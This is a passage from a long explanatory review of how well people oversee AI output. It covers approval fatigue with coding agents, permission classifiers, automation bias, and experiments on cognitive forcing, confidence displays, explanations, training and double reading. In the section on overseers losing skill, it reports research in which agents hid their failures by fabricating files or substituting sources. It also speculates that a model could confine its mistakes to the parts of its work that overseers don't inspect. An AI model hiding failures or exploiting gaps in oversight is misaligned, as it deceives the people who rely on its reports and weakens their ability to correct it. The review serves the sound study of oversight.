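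These figures also suggest that a tired reviewer adds little to a good automatic check. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, 864 would get past the people and 110 past the classifier. If people also reviewed everything the classifier allowed and caught 13.6% of its misses, about 95 would get past both. They might catch fewer if the commands that fool a classifier also tend to fool people. A full comparison would also need to count the safe commands each blocked, since people will get annoyed and switch off a classifier that stops too much useful work.

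Users supervise differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be better supervision with fewer approvals, or it could be the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do well for long.

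People seem more willing to object to an agent's plans than to its individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. This may be partly right, but a plan also contains more to dislike. A developer can reject one because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, without having caught anything dangerous.

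*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the heuristics developers use to cope with the difficulties of overseeing coding agents. Research on experienced developers has found that some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers what broke.

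Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting its AI make most of the permission decisions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as an option in March 2026, with safeguards that check actions before they run. In August it became the default for individual and team subscriptions, but large organizations and people who use the model through another company's cloud service still have to turn it on. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The 25% figure may partly reflect who chose auto mode, since keen programmers with routine tasks would probably have completed more changes anyway. Anthropic also benefits when customers let agents run for longer.

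Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his own coding but reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. For example, he checks each comment that Claude Code writes for him on a colleague's code before it goes out. He still exercises judgment, but only in a small share of cases, chosen because other people would have to deal with the mistakes.

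### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Switching off most approval requests would reduce fatigue, but people may lose the ability to oversee agents for other reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design and deploy agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

They argue that someone has to follow an agent while it works, because it can delete a file, leak private data or make an unauthorized payment before it finishes, and no one can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. That person is usually also the user, who has their own task to complete. The user has to keep track of the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses and what those tools return, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read.

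Most products show the user what the agent needs, usually an approval, but give little help in deciding whether to grant it. Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at finding and questioning evidence, so they become worse at oversight and approve more readily. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Much of this is Bainbridge's argument from 1983 applied to software that works faster and produces explanations in fluent English. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate their models partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired user approves a confident, skimmable summary more readily than a long one that discloses problems. If the company counts those approvals as successes, later versions of the agent may produce more summaries of that kind, which makes careful review even harder. This can happen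 without anyone intending it, whenever it is easier to get approval than to produce a correct result.

A model might learn which failures people tend to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures from users, for example by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. If a model could predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect, it could confine its mistakes to those parts. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of its mistakes than tests with ordinary errors suggest.

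The paper argues for a position without reporting an experiment of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The evidence for lost ability includes developers' own accounts of finding it hard to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether someone who has overseen agents for a year catches fewer errors than before. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is more relevant, but those people may have recovered by the next morning.

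The feedback loop is plausible but hypothetical, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It would be weaker at a company that also checked whether the agent's code worked. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and argue that this makes human feedback a less dependable way to correct a model. Training on AI feedback should also reduce the influence of tired approvals.

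One of the three objections the paper responds to is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This seems too pessimistic, because experienced users do appear to change their habits in Anthropic's data. It is unclear whether the new habits catch more errors.

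Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because the same tired person has to read them and explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. They also doubt that improved AI training will make oversight unnecessary, partly because users tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers even when these make them less skeptical. They want developers and employers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, through measures such as deliberate pauses and compulsory breaks.

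### Amazon's criticism and the case for keeping approval

Some large technology companies accept that people get worse at approving agents' actions, and conclude that people should do less of it. In a June 2026 interview in The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, the Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine said that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one, and compares this decline to alarm fatigue in emergency rooms.

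*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes Amazon's alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was working for. If an engineer's agent writes a script that causes an outage, the engineer is responsible. Narrow permissions and automatic checks are supposed to prevent most of the damage. Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running agents and has a commercial interest in removing the human reviewers who slow them down, though this doesn't make Brandwine wrong.

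The claim about declining attention fits the research on alarms and on long hours of checking. There is less evidence for the proposed replacement. Knowing who is responsible for an outage doesn't restore a deleted database, so preventing that damage depends mostly on permissions and automatic checks. Responsibility might make engineers more careful about what they let an agent do. But in a study by Mosier and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable for their use of automation did not significantly change their performance.

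Amazon responded to outages by requiring more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes. Internal documents had referred to a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

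This doesn't necessarily contradict Brandwine, who was criticizing rapid approval of one action after another. A senior engineer reading a whole code change has more context and time than someone facing the fiftieth request of the afternoon. But the incident also shows that people can cause an outage by trusting an agent even when there is no approval step. It is unclear whether the extra reviews have prevented any outages.

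The main argument for keeping some human approval is that some actions can't be undone. A classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands is much better than the testers were, but it still lets through about one in nine. If the classifier and the agent are similar AI models, they may also make the same mistake, whereas a person who knows that a database holds the only copy of last year's accounts might object. Asking that person takes only a few seconds. The AI Act will also require that someone can intervene in systems it classes as high-risk.

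If only such actions required approval, people would see a few requests a week instead of hundreds. That should reduce fatigue, but it would not make the dangerous requests easy to recognize. If nearly all of the remaining requests are fine, people may still get used to saying yes.

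## Which changes to the design of the review task help?

People who are used to clicking "approve" might think harder if the software required their own answer before showing the AI's, displayed the AI's confidence level, described the case without recommending anything, or gave reasons that are easy to check. Each of these changes has worked in at least one experiment. But the best-known one, having people answer first, failed in a trial with physicians that appeared in November 2026.

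### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Long before doctors took advice from AI, some hospitals tried to prevent hasty judgments by using checklists, asking doctors to pause before settling on a diagnosis, or making them rule out an alternative. These are forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision instead of teaching them about bias beforehand.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

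Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
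| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected. But they still did much worse than people with no AI on the questions where the AI was wrong, and forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy. The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

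If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points, though it could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes are especially harmful.

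Forcing also takes time. For the reviewer in the earlier example who checks 300 outputs in a shift, a 30-second wait for each would add two and a half hours. Asking reviewers to answer first could take even longer, since they would have to do most of the work the AI was supposed to save them.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion immediately. Those who liked and trusted their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organization that let its reviewers choose the design might therefore get one that makes errors harder to catch.

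Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for this depends on how the answers are scored. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. The share who found the right ingredient to replace rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others.

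Longer tasks may need a different kind of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes designs for reviewing an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Reviewers have to respond to at least one prompt about the plan instead of just clicking "Proceed". This takes much less time than redoing the work, but a hurried reviewer could probably answer the prompt without reading most of the plan.

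### Physicians who abandoned their own answers

Later tests of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering before seeing an AI's output would help physicians notice that the AI was failing. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

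The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they made it 90% accurate for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and wrong about all of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

With the AI's advice, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

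That gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. With groups of 24 and scores that varied this widely, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in ten. We can be more confident that deciding first brought no visible benefit.

The physicians who answered first did not give significantly less accurate initial answers as the AI got worse. But after seeing the AI's classification, they gave up some of their correct answers. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, in which people defer despite having looked at the evidence, so a procedure that makes them look at it can't do much to help.

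Deferring could have been reasonable early on. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, then whenever they disagree, the odds are six to one that the AI is right:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

A physician who answers before seeing the AI's answer can tell when the two disagree, but not which one is wrong. To know that, the physician would have to notice that the AI had changed. The rising rate of disagreement was a sign of this, since a physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 26% of recordings in the first block and 80% in the last.

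Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 42% of those who saw the AI's output before answering reported a decline, as did 33% of those who answered first. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

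Software could count these disagreements much more reliably than a person can, and it would only need to save the reviewer's first answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a screen for reading X-rays that records the reader's diagnosis and confidence before the AI's answer appears and again afterwards. Deciding first may therefore be more useful for showing an organization what its reviewers think than for improving their final decisions.

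Forcing may have worked better for meals than for heart sounds because the errors were easier to confirm. Someone who wonders whether the AI overlooked the rice can look at the photograph again. A physician who suspects a faint murmur can replay the recording, but may end up no more certain. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two differed in many other ways. The heart-sound trial also simulated a rapid, extreme failure, whereas a real system might get worse slowly or only for some patients.

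### The order of the two answers

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders using more participants. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions.

Some people answered each case alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. Others answered with the suggestion first and then again after the software had hidden it. Everyone answered twice so that both orders would take similar effort. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ reliably, either among physicians or among the public.

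The order did seem to affect how people reached that accuracy. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Among the public, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the groups that also saw a language model's explanations of the AI's suggestions.

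The 19-point increase is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four people. The measure also counts people as deferential if they didn't know the answer. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Someone with that accuracy would get two or three difficult cases all wrong about three-quarters of the time, even without deferring to the AI.

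Final accuracy in the study was the same whether clinicians thought for themselves before or after seeing the AI's output. The study therefore doesn't establish the conclusion of *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, that clinicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That conclusion may still be true.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. The German dermatologists described earlier decided first and kept most of their wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. The physicians in the heart-sound study, by contrast, gave up too many correct answers. So the order alone doesn't determine how people respond when the AI disagrees with them. Their response may also depend on how confident they are in their own skill and what they believe about the AI.

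### Nudges and confidence displays

A nudge is a lighter measure than forcing because it draws a reviewer's attention to a possible problem without requiring a response. Qazi and colleagues chose nudges as the extra safeguard in their trial with 72 AI-trained physicians.

Telling people when the AI is unsure is a simple nudge, but it did not help in the meal experiment. Participants who saw a note with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain about a suggestion did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and its explanation.

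Pilots have made better use of such information. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

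Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence because the pilots were experienced and the researchers measured what happened to the aircraft, not just what the pilots thought of the display.

Part of the benefit may have come from the task itself. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can soon feel that the aircraft is not recovering, whereas a loan officer who wrongly rejects an applicant may never find out. A low confidence reading can also help the pilot decide what to do next.

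Confidence displays have had mixed results with current AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which people accepted more of the recommendations marked as high-confidence but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. It also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy compared with AI advice alone.

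Whether a confidence display can help depends on what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. It marks 200 cases as low-confidence and gets 124 of them right, and it gets 776 of the other 800 right. A reviewer follows its advice on the 800 and decides the 200 alone:

| Reviewer's accuracy on the 200 low-confidence cases | Right on those cases | Right overall |
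|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answers | 124 | 900 |
| 70% | 140 | 916 |
| 55% | 110 | 886 |

The same display improves or worsens the results depending on the reviewer. Reviewers should take over only when they are more likely than the AI to be right about that kind of case, but many won't know whether they are. The display also makes reviewers less likely to check the high-confidence cases, which still contain 24 errors.

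The AI's stated confidence also has to match how often it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence answers can be wrong more often than the stated figure suggests. In the paper's experiment, people answered questions together with an AI, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their answers. The effect of confidence on switching depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

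People notice the AI's stated certainty, even if they don't use it well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI stated greater certainty. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

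A confidence display can also make people check less, though designers usually intend it to draw attention to doubtful cases. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas an AI had outlined on spinal scans. Showing where the AI was uncertain raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their review time from 45 seconds to 39. They may have checked the right places more efficiently, or the display may have reassured them. The trust ratings and review times don't show which happened, because neither measures how many errors the physicians caught.

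An organization could limit cognitive forcing to low-confidence cases, asking reviewers to answer first only when the AI is unsure. In the example above, the AI is wrong in 38% of those cases, well above the rough threshold of one-fifth at which forcing began to help in the meal experiment. Reviewers would answer 200 cases themselves instead of 1,000. This approach is an inference from separate experiments, and it would do nothing about errors the AI makes confidently.

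### Describing the problem or recommending an action

Software can also tell reviewers what it has found and leave the recommendation to them. Aviation researchers distinguish between status displays, which describe the situation, and command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. For a loan application, a status display might say that the applicant's income varies by half from month to month, while a command display would say "reject". (In the terms used earlier, the command display has a higher degree of automation.)

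The best-known test of the difference is Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither.

Pilots were worse off with inaccurate information than with no aid. The harm was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. The paper therefore suggests that status displays may be better unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

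This makes sense because a pilot who gets a description still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the description doesn't fit the situation. But inaccurate status displays also did harm. Groups of nine are too small to show how much safer status displays are.

Later research has not consistently found that software that informs people is safer than software that instructs them. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people were far more likely to miss a failure when the software only highlighted conflicts than when it resolved them.

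The two results may differ because the aids failed in different ways. Sarter and Schroeder's displays gave wrong information about a problem that the pilots could also feel in the aircraft's behavior, while Bowden and colleagues' software omitted a problem that participants had to find for themselves. Describing instead of recommending might therefore protect somewhat against wrong statements but little against omissions. No experiment here directly compares the two kinds of failure, and an AI summary can fail in both ways at once.

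Removing the recommendation deprives the reviewer of good advice as well as bad. Many of the professionals described earlier would have done better to copy the AI than to decide for themselves. A status display might lead such reviewers to follow fewer wrong recommendations but make more mistakes overall.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explaining the AI's reasoning should help reviewers spot flaws in it, but only if they examine each explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly don't, and instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

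The earlier comparison between the time a check takes and the time it is expected to save helps separate useful explanations from merely persuasive ones. If 1% of outputs are wrong, each error wastes an hour, and a check finds 90% of errors, a check saves about 32 seconds on average.

Suppose an AI says that a contract requires 90 days' notice. Finding the clause takes five minutes, so a reviewer who wanted only to save time wouldn't check. If the AI links to the clause, checking takes ten seconds and is worthwhile. A paragraph about why long notice periods are common in this industry might make the answer sound more plausible, but finding the clause would still take five minutes.

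*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. It also cites research showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, even when it is wrong.

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a difficult question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, it was 48.8%, but their confidence still rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they had much room to improve.

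Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the AI's diagnosis to members of the public. Every participant saw ten correct diagnoses and two incorrect ones. The table shows how much each way changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
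| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result, but the explanations seem to have moved people further towards the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, rather than helping them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. In every row, the loss when the AI was wrong is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain when it was right. People's average still improved because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, the written explanation would do worse than the confidence score alone if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

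The language model rarely invented features. More often, it described ambiguous ones as if they fitted the diagnosis, for example by calling a harmless mole asymmetric. Someone without medical training can look at the mole but can't easily judge how much asymmetry is normal, so the explanation was hard for them to check. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have encouraged a confident tone.

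Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which may be partly right, because medical students doing the same task were more easily misled. But the physicians got only about one case in nine right without help, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the experiment was a poor test of whether wrong advice would make them less accurate.

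The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. If this holds in practice, a physician's doubts would better indicate when a second opinion is needed.

Explanations have also helped specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. The score is the average of the share of melanomas they identified and the share of harmless lesions they cleared. But only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did not change. Dermatologists know what an irregular border looks like and can check an explanation against the image in seconds, which may be why explanations work better for specialists than for the public.

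*AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when explanations showed where and why it might fail than when they described its reasoning in general terms. For example, if an explanation said "the scan of page 3 was unreadable," a reviewer could check that page. But an AI can describe only the weaknesses that it or its developers know about.

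Designers sometimes hold back part of an answer so that the reviewer has to complete the reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people followed fewer wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw the complete solution. This suggests that people catch more errors when they have more to check the answer against, and that making them work harder helps mainly if it leads them to that evidence.

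### How the measures compare

The ratings in this table are judgments about how well the experiments support each measure for reviewing AI output.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Where researchers tested it | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that make an answer quicker to check | Moderate | Five studies with 731 people; the dermatologists' results are consistent with it | Some dermatologists did worse; the evidence shown may itself be incomplete |
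| Confidence shown case by case | Moderate for pilots, mixed for AI advice | Instructor pilots in a simulator; medical and question-answering tasks | Can raise trust and shorten checks; doesn't help if reviewers struggle with the same cases as the AI |
| Cognitive forcing, including deciding first | Mixed | Helped online workers judging meals; failed in psychiatric risk decisions and with heart sounds | Takes time, feels complex to users and may lead them to reject good advice |
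| Describing the situation without recommending an action | Weak | Groups of nine pilots; an air traffic experiment points the other way | Reviewers lose good recommendations and may miss whatever the display omits |
| A note when the AI is unsure | Weak, with no benefit found | Online workers judging meals | None established |
| Fluent explanations that reviewers can't easily check | Moderate evidence of harm when the AI is wrong | Members of the public judging skin lesions | Raise accuracy when the AI is right, which can hide the harm |

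## Which training and staffing measures help?

An organization that buys its AI software may have no control over what reviewers see on the screen, but it does control how it trains them, how many cases each of them gets, what their managers judge them on, and whether anyone else looks at the same case. Telling reviewers about automation bias is easy but seems to help a little at best. There is better evidence for letting them practice with a system that fails, although people learn less from it than one might hope.

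### Warnings and reminders

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They used the same sort of aid as in the experiment described earlier. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

A third of the students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another third were told that they must check every one. The rest were also told to check every instruction, and were given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with each instruction.

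| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

The word "Verify" had no detectable effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction can remind students of the warning, but when an instruction is missing, nothing prompts them to recall it.

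Skitka reports that students who got the explanation did significantly better than both other groups. A rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations supports only the larger difference, between 3.84 and 2.59. So the order and the explanation together probably helped, but it isn't clear how much the explanation added. These students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions shortly after being told about this mistake.

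Professionals may benefit even less. Mosier and colleagues' *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), a study of 48 professional pilots, found no effect from briefings or prompts.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends qualification standards for users because misunderstanding what a system can do contributes significantly to harm. Such standards are a sensible minimum, since a reviewer who doesn't know that an AI summary can leave out a page has no reason to check for missing pages. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on language models and still did worse when given flawed recommendations, so passing a course is weak evidence that someone will catch errors.

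### Practice with a system that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. They used the simulated life-support system from the space-capsule experiments, with an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. The results cover 23 engineering students.

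All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. The students recorded every fault they noticed and got feedback after each unit, so nobody could overlook the failures. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

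| Error in the test | Practiced with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The difference on the first fault is large, though each percentage is based on only about ten people. The students who had practiced also opened more readings while the aid indicated no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

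The students who had only been warned had nearly caught up by the second missed fault. They apparently learned from the first failure in the test what the others had learned in training. An organization could leave reviewers to learn on the job if it can tolerate the first failure. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, people who had dealt with several routine faults also did significantly worse when a fault coincided with the first failure of their diagnostic aid.

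Practice with missed alarms did not, however, help trainees deal with the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which their group found the opposite pattern. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard about them, though still not completely, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was reporting no fault. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the others.

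If this holds for AI, a reviewer of contract summaries who has practiced on misstated notice periods may still overlook a missing liability clause. Training would have to include each important kind of error the system makes, mixed with enough correct outputs that trainees don't learn to reject everything. In the Berlin training, eight of the ten alarms worked. Trainees would also need feedback on which errors they missed.

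The benefit may not last. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well as the one at the end. Only two of the 44 with early experience followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. But this advantage came almost entirely from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Followed it, with early experience | Followed it, without |
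|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups showed no visible difference, at two against three. The groups are too small to prove that the protection wore off, and the students with early experience still opened more of the necessary readings without taking significantly longer over their checks. But these results don't suggest that one training day protects a reviewer for a year. Planting known errors in everyday work could keep the experience fresh and show who catches them.

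### Answering for the result

Managers often respond to careless checking by making someone accountable for the checks. In the engine-fire study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, this had no significant effect on professional pilots, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what 181 students were held accountable for in a flight simulation with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid, but those accountable for their speed did not.

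The obvious explanation for why accountability helps is that people think more carefully about a decision when they expect to justify it to others. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites experiments from the 1980s in which accountability reduced some biases and led to more complex thought. Wilkins also cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as further evidence that accountability improves performance.

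But the result might have little to do with being answerable to anyone. Telling people that they will answer for accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. Someone with three tasks and limited attention will put more effort into the one that counts, and if speed counts, following the aid at once is a good strategy. This explains the speed result better than social pressure does, because those participants also had to answer to someone. To separate the explanations, researchers would need another group that had accuracy as its goal but didn't expect to justify anything.

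On either explanation, what people are accountable for matters. A manager who asks for careful review but ranks reviewers by cases per hour makes them accountable for speed. An employer can also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, for instance by requiring a written reason only for overrides. The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier used tools they doubted partly because doing so reduced their professional risk, and more accountability of that kind would presumably make them defer more. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances would remove the imbalance, but this is an inference that these experiments did not test.

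### A second person on the same task

In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. One student acted as pilot and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Participants in the experiment followed 54% of the six wrong instructions on average. If two people each followed 54% independently, and either could stop the other, the pair would follow only 29%, or fewer than two. The actual pairs did much worse, so the second student usually failed to notice the problem or to speak up in time.

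Some of the failure may be due to the multiplication, but social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, may also play a part. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those in groups of three, who could each assume that somebody else was watching, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

The researchers had some reason to expect the opposite, because people often perform better when others are present. According to one theory, the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most easily, which improves performance on familiar tasks and can impair it on difficult ones. The researchers hoped that the easiest response would be to watch the gauges, but when an aid is usually right, the easiest response may be to follow the aid.

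A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in professional two-pilot crews, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Two independent readings

In many European countries, two people read each screening mammogram separately, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. Each reader has to give their own answer and doesn't have to interrupt a colleague to disagree.

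In the Norwegian data described earlier, a radiologist midway through a batch of mammograms caught about 86% of the cancers that at least one of the two readers caught. Only the second reader caught the other 14%.

Suppose that each reviewer of AI output independently has a catch rate c and a wrongful override rate f, and that the organization accepts a change from either of them. Then:

catch rate of the pair = 1 − (1 − c)²

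wrongful override rate of the pair = 1 − (1 − f)²

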